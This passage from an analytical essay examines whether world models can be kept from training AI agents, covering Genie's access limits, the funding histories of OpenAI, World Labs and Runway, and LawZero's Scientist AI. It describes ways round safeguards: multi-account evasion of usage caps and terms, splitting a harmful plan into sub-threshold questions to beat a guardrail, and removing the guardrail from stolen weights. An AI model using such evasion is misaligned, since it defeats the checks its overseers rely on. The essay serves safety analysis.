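or one in 200. With the invented figure of 0.2 for an idea that few people are pursuing, it is 0.67. A team could move from the second situation to the first in an afternoon by publishing an impressive demonstration, even if it withheld the weights, the code and the theory.

### How much a limit on access slows training

Suppose a team does what Google did and lets outsiders use a running model through accounts. How much agent training could they do?

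Assume that an agent needs 100 million steps of practice and that each frame is one step. At 24 frames per second, this takes

100,000,000 / 24 ≈ 4.17 million seconds,

or about 1,160 hours. Divided into sessions of 60 seconds, that is some 69,000 sessions. One account running day and night would need 48 days, not counting the time it takes to set up each world.

The figure of 100 million is realistic. Hafner and three colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps of play, starting with no knowledge of the game. An agent that already understands pictures and instructions, such as SIMA 2, may need much less practice to learn a new task, although the SIMA Team does not say how many steps it used in Genie 3.

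An account that runs 1,440 sessions a day is easy to spot, so a patient outsider would spread the work over many accounts. The table assumes 100 accounts with 30 sessions a day each, which looks like half an hour of play by an enthusiastic customer. It covers direct training and three amounts of recorded experience that researchers have used to build or adapt their own simulators.

| What the outsider wants | Hours in the model | Sessions of 60 seconds | Time with 100 accounts |
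|---|---|---|---|
| Enough play to learn a simulator of one simple Atari game, as in the 2022 transformer system | 2 | 120 | About an hour's share of one day's quota |
| As much as V-JEPA 2's robot recordings | 62 | 3,720 | Just over a day |
| 100 million steps of direct training | 1,157 | 69,444 | 23 days |
| As much as Dreamer 4's recordings of Minecraft | 2,541 | 152,460 | 51 days |

An account cost $250 a month when Starling Lab tried the app, and Google's May announcement refers to a $200 plan. At $200 each, 100 accounts cost $20,000 a month. That price would deter a student but not a company or a government.

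The team would have to limit each of the outsider's 100 accounts to about one session a day to stretch 100 million steps over two years, the length of the safety work in the earlier examples. Honest researchers would then also get one minute a day, and the outsider could double the speed by opening another 100 accounts.

The first two rows are more worrying for the team. An outsider who trains a copy of the model on its recorded output can then train agents in that copy without limit. Project Genie lets users download videos of their explorations, and they can easily log their key presses. The copy would cover only the kinds of situation in the recordings, and 62 hours was enough for V-JEPA 2 only because it had already been trained on other video. But an outsider can now start with an open model such as LingBot-World and improve it with the better model's output.

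### What each restriction prevents

Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026) explains that Google caps sessions at 60 seconds because generating a world in real time takes so much computing. The cap was never meant as a safeguard against agents, and such a limit loosens as computing gets cheaper. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Genie 4 already keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes.

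The cap does restrict what an agent can learn directly. *Google expands access to Project Genie* (Jacobs) notes that each world resets after about a minute. The user can run it again, but whatever the agent collected or built is gone. Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes a human about 20 minutes, which would be about 20 sessions. An agent can still learn the individual stages of a long task if each session starts from a picture of a later stage, much as Dreamer 4's imagined runs start from moments in a recording.

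The cap hardly matters for short tasks. A session contains 1,440 frames. With Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997 per step, a reward at the end of the session counts for about 1.3 per cent (0.997¹⁴⁴⁰) of an immediate one. An agent trained with this discount would have ignored nearly everything after the first minute even without the cap.

Google's general terms of service forbid customers to use AI-generated content from its services to develop machine-learning models, which would seem to rule out training an agent on Genie's output. A large company with a reputation and a legal department will probably obey. Google can close a violator's account and sue, but by the time it notices, the customer may already have a trained policy or enough recordings to train one. The terms also protect Google's lead over competitors without binding Google itself. A small team that copied them would have to add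 a promise not to train agents with its own model.

Identity checks would do more than any of these limits. If the team gives access only to twenty researchers it knows, nobody can open 100 accounts, and the team can enforce a limit on total use. Suppose each researcher runs 100 one-minute simulations for a safety study. That makes 2,000 sessions, or 2.9 million steps, about 3 per cent of what direct training took in the example. The team could therefore set a quota that allows the study but stops anyone from training a DreamerV3 from scratch inside the service. A researcher could still keep the recordings and use them to build a simulator of a narrow subject, so the team would again have to rely on choosing researchers it can trust.

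Google, by contrast, is moving towards more customers and more automated use. The Indian Express reports that it plans to offer Genie 4 to selected partners through the Gemini API, which would let a customer's program send actions to the model and receive frames without a person at a keyboard. Agent training requires this kind of access. In its announcement, DeepMind recommends Genie 4 for developing training environments for robots and agents.

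## OpenAI, World Labs and Runway: how funding shaped the work

Google built Genie with agents in mind and paid for it out of its own profits. Ruthenis's group would start with very little money and the intention of keeping its model from being used to train agents. The commenter who doubted him compared the group to OpenAI, which also began with good intentions and donations.

OpenAI's first public release, in April 2016, was a toolkit for training agents, and it never promised to avoid working on them. It did promise to work without financial pressure, but gave up much of that promise once computing became expensive. World Labs and Runway, two companies that build world models, made neither promise, and both had moved into robot control by September 2026.

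### OpenAI's promises and what replaced them

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit that would pursue AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

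Within weeks the founders were privately less committed to openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

OpenAI says its leaders realised in 2017 that general AI would cost billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They talked with Musk about adding a for-profit company. He wanted to own a majority of it and be its chief executive, and later proposed that Tesla take OpenAI over. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

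| Date | What OpenAI promised or changed | Reason it gave | Position of the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Research free of the need for profit | AI should benefit everyone | It was the whole organisation |
| April 2018 | The Charter, which puts OpenAI's duty to humanity first | General AI was coming and would take substantial resources | Unchanged |
| March 2019 | A company whose first investors can earn at most 100 times their money | Billions of dollars for computing and staff | Its board controls the company and receives everything above the limit |
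| October 2025 | Ordinary shares with no limit on returns | Hundreds of billions of dollars for computing | It appoints the company's directors and owns about 26 per cent |

In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to general AI first, and to start assisting it. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. The Charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so an organisation could keep every promise in the Charter and still build the most capable agent in the world.

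### What control the nonprofit kept

OpenAI's 2019 structure had real safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July on these terms.

The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't about whether to build agents, and OpenAI's later review concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. It still matters for a small team because the directors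 had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out when the staff, the investors and the supplier of the computers opposed them.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It said that investors able to provide the money it now needed wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure. Some had reportedly made part of their funding conditional on the change. In an open letter, former employees, legal scholars and others argued that control over the company was the charity's most important asset and that no payment could make up for losing it. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

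Under the final terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release. Critics say that all but one of the Foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

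The removal of the limit on returns is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose investors have put in $10 billion with an average limit of 20 times their money, and ignore the employees' share. Under the old terms they get the first $200 billion that the company ever pays out, and the nonprofit gets the rest. Under the new terms the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of everything. The two are equal when the total payout V satisfies

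V − 200 = 0.26V, so V ≈ 270 billion dollars.

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if the payout is smaller, and worse if it is larger. At $1,000 billion, it gets $260 billion instead of the $800 billion it would have received under the old terms. These inputs are invented, and the real limits differed between investors. But the old rule mattered most if the company was enormously successful, which was the case it was designed for.

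An October 2025 agreement also gave Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing, rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after OpenAI achieves general AI. Microsoft's earlier licence had excluded general AI once the nonprofit's board declared that OpenAI had achieved it. A world-model team that accepts computing in return for a licence would give its supplier rights to the model the team most wants to protect.

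### The two sides' cases, and the lawsuit

OpenAI defends the change by arguing that a nonprofit without enough computers would have had no influence over how others built general AI. Google could spend far more than any group of donors, and OpenAI had already said in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to influence AI's effect on society. It points out that Musk himself wrote in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the change took effect, roughly a thousand times all the donations.

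The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI justified its concessions at every stage by the need to match rivals' spending. A rival can always spend more, so the same argument can always justify further concessions. But the critics have not shown that a purely charitable OpenAI would have stayed at the frontier, and MIRI, which did remain a charity, had no comparable product to govern.

Musk sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. In May 2026 an advisory jury in California found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The trial therefore did not settle whether the change broke OpenAI's promises. Donors to a small team may also find a founding promise hard to enforce, especially if they are slow to notice the change.

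### World Labs: from 3D scenes to robot training

Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in San Francisco in 2024. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* gives its initial funding as $230 million, with Andreessen Horowitz among the lead investors. In December 2024 the company showed 3D worlds that people could explore in a web browser, according to the list of posts in its *Research & Insights*. Its first product, Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into lasting 3D scenes, followed in November 2025. In January 2026 the company began letting other firms' programs generate such scenes automatically.

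Until February 2026, World Labs' product looked like a tool for designers and film-makers. That month the company raised another $1 billion and said it would build world models for storytelling, creativity, robotics and scientific discovery. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the deal, lists AMD and its rival Nvidia among the investors. The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* reports that Autodesk, which makes design software, invested $200 million.

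Five months later the company bought SceniX, which builds simulations for training robots. World Labs (2026) called robotics the place "where spatial intelligence becomes physical". A week after that it explained how the technology works in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026):

1. Engineers record a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects, the surroundings and some demonstrations.
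2. They reconstruct the task as an interactive simulation and check that the same movements produce the same result in both.
3. They generate variations of it, with different objects, clutter, lighting, friction, camera positions and starting positions for the robot.
4. They train policies in these variations and compare how well each policy does in simulation and on the real machine.

World Labs claims that robots trained this way learned complex handling tasks with no real-world training data, then worked for hours on physical machines. The simulation starts from recordings of the real task, however, so the claim is narrower than it sounds. It is also the company's account of its own product. World Labs describes the simulator as a place where "agents can act, learn, and be evaluated", and argues that a shortage of experience holds robots back more than network design does.

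On 1 September World Labs announced a larger model, trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Its *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model can reconstruct a place from two or three photographs, generate a minute of video along a chosen camera path, and turn recordings into material for robot simulations. The model's performance improves with more computing during training, and World Labs expects that to continue. This makes computing a permanent expense, because the company can always use new funding to train a better model.

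Four weeks later World Labs agreed to sell itself to AMD for shares worth $8.2 billion. AMD had begun as a technical partner, helping World Labs train and run models on its chips, and had since invested at least twice, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. In its announcement, World Labs (2026) said it was selling to scale its work, reach more people and get "closer to the hardware". Li wrote that AI is "hobbled in efficiency" without a focused hardware effort, as quoted in ITPro's *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (2026).

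AMD's purchase of World Labs was instead "a talent and model-insight buy", according to an analyst quoted in Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist*. The analyst meant that AMD would learn what its future chips have to run. The sale closed on 13 November, when the shares were worth about $8.0 billion, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Li now reports to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su.

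None of this broke a promise. As early as May 2024, Li described spatial intelligence as AI that perceives, reasons about and *acts* in three-dimensional space, so robots were always part of the plan. It is hard to say how much the investors sped this up. Andreessen Horowitz's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* presents the SceniX purchase enthusiastically, but investors usually do that for companies they own. World Labs belonged to a supplier two and a half years after its founding, which shows how fast control can change. AMD and World Labs both say they want to make open models widely available. If they publish a strong simulator's weights, anyone can train agents in it.

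### Runway: a video business that moved into robots anyway

Runway, a New York company, sold tools for film-makers and released one of the first commercial video generators. Its co-chief executive, Anastasis Germanidis, first wrote about "general world models" in December 2023, almost three years before the company presented a robot model.

Germanidis describes Runway's plan in *Runway*, an essay he wrote with the newsletter *Not Boring* while Runway was sponsoring the newsletter. The plan has four stages, starting with entertainment and moving to other kinds of video, robotics and finally science. On 8 September 2026, Runway announced that it had bought Kinetix, a research laboratory in Paris. On 30 September it presented Praxis-1, a robot model with open weights. Robot recordings are scarce, so Runway first trains on video, which is plentiful. A robotics company then trains the model further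 on recordings from its own machines. Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, is working with Runway to do this.

Germanidis says Runway's video, interface and robot models share one trained core and differ only in their later training. Meta and Nvidia took the same shortcut, and Runway has built a product line on it.

Runway's case suggests that a shortage of money isn't the only thing that pushes companies towards agents. Its video business was growing quickly and was supposed to pay for the research. Germanidis reports that the company added more than $100 million of annual recurring revenue in the previous quarter. So a team that supported itself harmlessly, such as by selling simulated scenery, would still have to decide what to do with a model that could also control a robot.

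### What other investors were paying for

The table shows what six companies have said publicly. They may have told investors something else in private.

| Company | Money raised | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| World Labs | $230 million, then $1 billion | World models for storytelling, creativity, robotics and science |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan |
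| Rhoda AI | $450 million | Industrial robots that act on predicted video |
| Odyssey | $310 million | Simulations of the physical world in 3D |
| General Intuition | $133.7 million | Models learned from game recordings, and agents that move through space |
| Embo | $110 million | Humanoid robots that can work in unfamiliar places |

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs in Paris, describes a world model in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Under that definition, a world model is incomplete without an agent to use it.

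The sums for AMI Labs and General Intuition come from *World Models: Computing the Uncomputable* (2026), which General Intuition's Pim De Witte wrote with *Not Boring*. His company grew out of Medal, a service where players share clips of their games. The clips come with the players' actions, the scarcest kind of data. The essay describes the aim as building models and agents, "trained in dreams", that direct machines in the physical world.

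Rhoda AI trains its model on hundreds of millions of internet videos and then on a smaller amount of robot data. Its robots predict the next moments as video, turn the prediction into movements, and look again, repeating this every few hundred milliseconds, according to Evertiq's *Rhoda raises $450 million to advance robotic intelligence* (2026). The predictor runs continuously inside the agent, so nobody has to convert it for use in one.

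Embo is the most telling of the six. The company-profile site Standout lists Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan as Embo's people, and AI newsletters describe Hafner as the founder of a new start-up. The two appear to have founded Embo together, though the profile doesn't give their titles. Both left Google DeepMind, where they had been first and second author on the Dreamer 4 paper. Playtech's *NVIDIA investește într-un startup care a atras 110 milioane de dolari* (2026) reports that investors including Nvidia's venture arm backed them in November 2026, fourteen months after that paper appeared. Embo says it aims to automate physical labour. It plans to train a model on internet video, adapt it with data from its own robots, and let the robots practise in imagined situations. It hasn't yet shown that this works reliably.

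Some companies do not sell robots. Overworld, a very small firm in Rhode Island, builds game worlds that change as the player moves through them, and Odyssey's 55 employees work on simulation. But The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup* reports that Odyssey's backers include IQT, an investment fund with links to the CIA, and that Odyssey runs on Amazon's chips. A state or a supplier can thus legally form ties with a world model's developer by investing in it.

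### Why agents earn more: Gwern's argument

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, published the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016. A *tool AI* in his sense only informs people, who then decide and act. His economic argument against relying on such systems can be set out in four premises.

1. *A person in the loop costs time and money.* Someone has to read each forecast, choose an action and carry it out. An agent skips these steps.
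2. *The skills of an agent also improve its predictions.* A system that can choose actions can choose what to study, which experiment to run, how long to think and which program to consult. A passive predictor learns only from what people give it.
3. *Users can therefore gain twice by switching to an agent*, because it both acts faster and knows more.
4. *Competitors respond to each other.* If one company switches, the others lose customers until they do the same, so an industry of tools is unstable even if everyone in it would prefer tools.

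Google's data centres illustrate the first premise. In 2016 DeepMind's networks predicted how changes to the cooling equipment would affect energy use, and recommended settings to the operators. The operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the predictor became an agent. By 2018 the system was changing the settings itself, within limits the operators had set.

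The second premise is similar to Byrnes's objection that a good world model needs an agent to build it. Both have the same weakness, because AlphaFold 3 and GPT-2 learned well without an agent.

The fourth premise requires rivals with a comparable model, so it does not apply to a team that is alone with its world model, at least until its head start ends. But the first premise applies even to a team that is alone. The team has to finish its safety work within the head start, and a person querying the model by hand is slow. Letting a program choose the queries would shorten P, the time the safety work takes, but it would also be the first step in building the agent the team had vowed not to build.

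### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, disputes where this leads. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. To develop a medicine, a company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their effects, a third to plan the trials and a fourth to check the other three for mistakes. Each service has a limited task and budget, and stops when the task is done. The collection as a whole is general because some services develop new ones.

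Drexler does not dispute Gwern's first premise, since he expects people to automate actions as well as forecasts, but he denies that a single system with lasting goals in the world is the most efficient arrangement. The disagreement depends on whether, in practice, one system trained on everything does better than many specialised ones that pass work to each other. Companies will merge the specialised systems if passing work between them loses information or time, and will keep them separate if specialists are cheaper and easier to check.

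So far the evidence is mixed. Runway sells several separate products, as Drexler would expect, but trains one core for all of them. General-purpose agents have also sold very well since 2025, though customers mostly give them tasks with a clear end.

Even if Drexler is right, Ruthenis's group would have little protection against co-option. A world model would be one service in the collection, and anyone could connect it to a planning service. The resulting agents might be less dangerous because each would have a narrow job, but the group could not rely on customers to keep the jobs narrow.

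### Where trials are expensive

Gwern explains why people would want agents, and Sherry Yang of New York University explains why the people building them now want world models. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, she argues that reinforcement learning has had less success outside fields like games and mathematics because each trial takes so much time or other resources. An agent learning to do machine-learning research may need days for a single action, because the action is to train a network. If each action takes two days, a thousand in sequence take about five and a half years.

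Running many slow trials at once causes a mathematical problem. By the time a result arrives, the policy has changed, so the result describes what an older policy did. The usual correction multiplies each recorded action's influence on training by the ratio

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

the probability that the present policy would choose action *a* in situation *s*, divided by the probability when the trial began. Suppose each update makes some action 5 per cent more likely. After one update the ratio is 1.05, but after 50 it is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, and a few old trials dominate the training. Engineers often cut such ratios off near 1, but then the old trials teach the policy hardly anything.

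Yang considers three ways around this and finds them all inadequate. Imitating experts requires expensive demonstrations, and the resulting agents handle new situations badly. Learning from a fixed set of old records is unstable and usually limited to one task. Hand-written simulators differ too much from reality. She proposes that agents do most of their learning in a world model and use the real world mainly to collect data and check results. The new data improves both the agent and the model.

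She also argues that agents should practise on simulated computers for safety, because an agent practising on a real person's computer could move money or do other damage that nobody can undo. This argument is sound, but like Google's argument for Genie, it addresses only accidents during training.

By a rough calculation, training an agent in a world model instead of on a real robot could save its builder about $65,000, more than Ruthenis's grant for a whole year. The calculation assumes 100 million steps of practice, as in the example with Genie. At Dreamer 4's speed, this takes about 1,320 hours on one processor, which would cost about $4,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. A real robot that makes 20 movements a second needs about 1,390 hours, which would cost about $69,000 if the robot and its attendant cost $50 an hour, not counting any damage the robot does.

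Yang's paper is a position paper, and some of the difficulties she lists may have other solutions. But if she is even partly right, a general world model is most valuable for training agents in fields where they have no other cheap place to practise, and a team that keeps its model away from agents gives up that use.

### What reaches a team of ten

Ruthenis's plan begins with theory, which needs little computing power. The group will come under pressure when it has to train something large. Nvidia used 256 processors for DreamDojo's main training. At $3 an hour each, that many would cost about $18,400 a day, so the $1 million a year that Ruthenis could usefully spend would last 54 days, with nothing left for salaries. He may be right that a good algorithm needs far less computing power, but if he is wrong, the obvious places to seek help are companies such as AMD, Amazon and Google, which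 have computers to offer and want to know what people run on them. A team could pay for its processors and refuse any partnership, but it would then get much less done with the same grant.

Hiring is difficult even for charities. In 2016, when OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit, it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million. Ruthenis's $1 million, divided among ten people, comes to $100,000 each before any other costs. He would have to find people who care more about the purpose than the pay, as MIRI did when it added eight researchers in two years. The cheapest way to compete for staff is to promise them shares, but that would be a mistake here, because shares gave OpenAI's employees a strong reason in November 2023 to want the business to continue as it was. A group that issues no shares will lose some recruits, but its staff will have no shares to sell.

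Without shares, nobody can buy the group against its members' wishes, but a buyer could hire its members instead. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, without acquiring the company. Odyssey's latest valuation of $1.45 billion comes to about $26 million per employee. Most of that belongs to investors and founders, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a buyer might offer, but it is 260 times the $100,000 salary. All ten members would have to refuse such offers for as long as the secret mattered. In California, where many likely recruits live, the law makes it nearly impossible to stop a former employee from joining a competitor. The group could forbid former employees to take its files or reveal its secrets, but could not prevent them from using their general skill.

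Larger grants would ease these three pressures but not the fourth, competition from rivals. The companies in the table have together raised about $3.3 billion, most of it in 2026, and any of them may produce a simulator good enough for training powerful agents. If that seemed close, the team would face the choice that OpenAI's founders described when they worried about Google. It could keep to its plan and perhaps lose its influence, or use its own model first because it trusts itself more than the others. The members could decide to use it without any investor suggesting it, out of the same concern about dangerous AI for which Ruthenis would have chosen them.

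## LawZero: a nonprofit set up to build a predictor that does not act

A group without investors can still decide to turn its own model into an agent. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, hopes to avoid this by having no shareholders and building an AI without goals. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, for his work on neural networks. He has far more money than Ruthenis and publishes his methods.

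### How a Scientist AI would work

A few months before LawZero's launch, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design called *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model generates theories to explain a set of observations, and a neural network called the *inference machine* uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. This world model produces statements about causes rather than the video frames that Genie 3 produces, but the system can still predict what follows from an action.

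Each theory gets a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it fits:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory).

Suppose someone logged the heated room only on weekdays. One theory is that the heater warms the room by one degree every ten minutes. Another adds "except on Sundays", which takes ten more bits to write. Both fit the log equally well, so the first gets 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight of the second. If a user asks whether the heater will warm the room on a Sunday, the ideal answer averages over the two theories, giving a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent. Ordinary training could leave a network fully confident in either theory.

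The inference machine would learn largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to how AlphaGo learned to play Go better than any human, by practising on games generated from rules that fit on a page. The comparison is awkward for anyone who wants a predictor without agents, because AlphaGo is an agent. The methods for weighing theories are also unproven at scale. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried them only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a small network to generate.

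### Why goals should not arise

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and *affordances* (ways to act on the world) to be dangerous. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no affordances because it can only return a probability.

They give several reasons to expect that the system will not develop goals. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it answers. Each consistent question has a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot pursue a plan from one to the next. A theory that contained a hidden agenda would also be longer, and so would get less weight. Ten extra bits of instructions would divide its weight by 1,024, and a real agenda would need many more.

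Bengio and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the second reason. If a question assumes something impossible, any probability is a formally correct answer, and a hidden agent could exploit this. They would reject such questions, along with those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

These arguments make it less likely that the system becomes an agent by accident, but someone could still turn it into one on purpose.

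### Asking which action works best

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks it what to do to achieve a goal, follows the answer, and includes the resulting observations in the next question. They expect that someone might do this for military or economic purposes.

A short program can do the same by planning, as in the section on Dreamer 4. In the heated room, it asks every ten minutes whether "on" or "off" is more likely to bring the room nearer 20 degrees, and sets the switch accordingly. In general, it chooses

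a* = the action a with the highest Q(goal | observations so far, do(a)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and do(a) means that someone takes action a. The program never asks for advice, so a rule against answering "What should I do?" would not stop it. It also provides the missing memory by copying the whole log into each question.

Harder tasks have too many possible plans to compare them all, but an ordinary language model could generate twenty sensible ones. The program would then need only twenty queries per decision.

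This agent is less worrying in one respect than one trained by reinforcement learning, because its goal is written in code that people can read and they can use the same predictor to forecast harm. But Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of agents even without a formal reward. A search for the plan most likely to succeed resembles reward maximisation and may find loopholes in a safety rule.

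Their own research plan also includes something close to a policy. To choose useful experiments, they would train an *experiment generator*:

1. The generator proposes an experiment.
2. The program draws a plausible theory from the world model.
3. The Scientist AI simulates the result, assuming that the theory is true.
4. From many such runs, a second network learns to estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about the theories.
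5. The generator learns to propose informative experiments more often, and people decide whether to carry them out.

A programmer who replaced "reduces uncertainty" with "increases profit" could use much the same procedure to train a generator of profitable actions. Reinforcement learning in a simulator works in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues want a world model that identifies where its predictions are uncertain, so that a policy can't easily exploit its mistakes. That would make the model both a safer predictor and a better simulator for training an agent.

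### The safety argument of 2026

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical version of the case. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in the effects of its predictions, and sets two requirements for its training.

First, the data must separate claims from facts. If someone writes "the heater is broken" on a note, the data records that they wrote it, and the predictor separately estimates whether it is true. The predictor then learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them, so it should not pick up their goals. Second, training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers.

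The paper illustrates the second idea with a number z that moves up or down by one at each step, where publishing a prediction shifts the odds. Let b(z) be the predicted probability of a step up, minus one half. In the symmetrical set-up of the example, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

A predictor steering the number to 5 would have to push it upwards both at 3 and at −3, so b(3) and b(−3) would both be positive, which the equation rules out. The equation does not rule out steering towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It applies only to the predictor, so a program that reads the forecasts and decides which to publish could still steer the number to 5.

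The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error. C is the most that training can multiply this share. As a hypothetical example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

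The errors would not be independent if they had a common cause, and Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative. Nobody can compute R or C directly, so the theorem shows what has to be small but does not prove that it is small. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they give no algorithm for it.

LawZero's argument does not cover the cases most important for co-option, which are deliberate misuse of an honest predictor and the safety of agents built on top of one. LawZero writes that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent, and its own design allows for this. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can inspect would handle actions such as searching or using tools.

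### What the guardrail can stop

The main technical safeguard against misuse is a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to estimate whether an answer would cause harm. Let H be a harmful event that the developer has defined. The guardrail compares two cases:

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it), where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)].

The guardrail withholds an answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, Δ is about 0.69, so a guardrail with α set to 0.5 withholds it.

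A user can get around this by splitting a plan into small questions. Suppose ten answers each have a Δ of 0.4, just under the threshold, and their effects add up. Together they multiply the odds of harm by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 5.2 per cent. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for a series of answers. A guardrail that sees a user's history could enforce the budget, but a user with several accounts could spread the questions among them.

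Defining H is hard too. A developer who wanted to prevent agent training would have to refuse questions about the results of actions, but scientists ask those questions too. A narrower rule that covered only harmful actions would miss the program in the heated room, because heating a room harms nobody.

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the guardrail, which is a comparison in separate code and takes no training to remove. They could also pick the action with the highest estimated harm. A reversed sign in GPT-2's training once had a similar effect, and the model learned to write what its trainers had rated worst. The guardrail therefore protects against misuse by customers but offers little protection against thieves, governments or LawZero's own staff.

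Bengio and colleagues do not claim that technical measures are enough. They also call for security around the system, laws and international treaties.

### A guardrail has no finishing date

Ruthenis wants to keep his model away from agents until it has helped solve the problem. LawZero wants its predictor to supervise agents that other companies build, and Bengio and colleagues would also use it to evaluate those agents during training and suggest changes. LawZero therefore plans to do much of what Ruthenis would call co-option, as long as the predictor stays in place as a guardrail.

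This changes the head-start test. The time needed for protective work, P, is finite if the work is a proof or a medicine. But a guardrail has to operate as long as dangerous agents exist, and Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, so no head start is long enough. LawZero can reasonably reply that companies are building agents anyway, so an honest monitor helps even if the same technology also makes agents better. The net effect depends on whether developers use the technology to monitor their agents as well as to improve them.

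LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues also leave open the possibility of building a powerful agent themselves. They write that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, and that a Scientist AI could first help find out whether such an agent is possible. To control general agents, they suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached.

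### LawZero's money, board and promises

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025 and promised to put safety before commercial imperatives. It had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that the Gates Foundation was also a backer by January 2026. In February LawZero had about 30 employees and planned to have more than 100 within a year.

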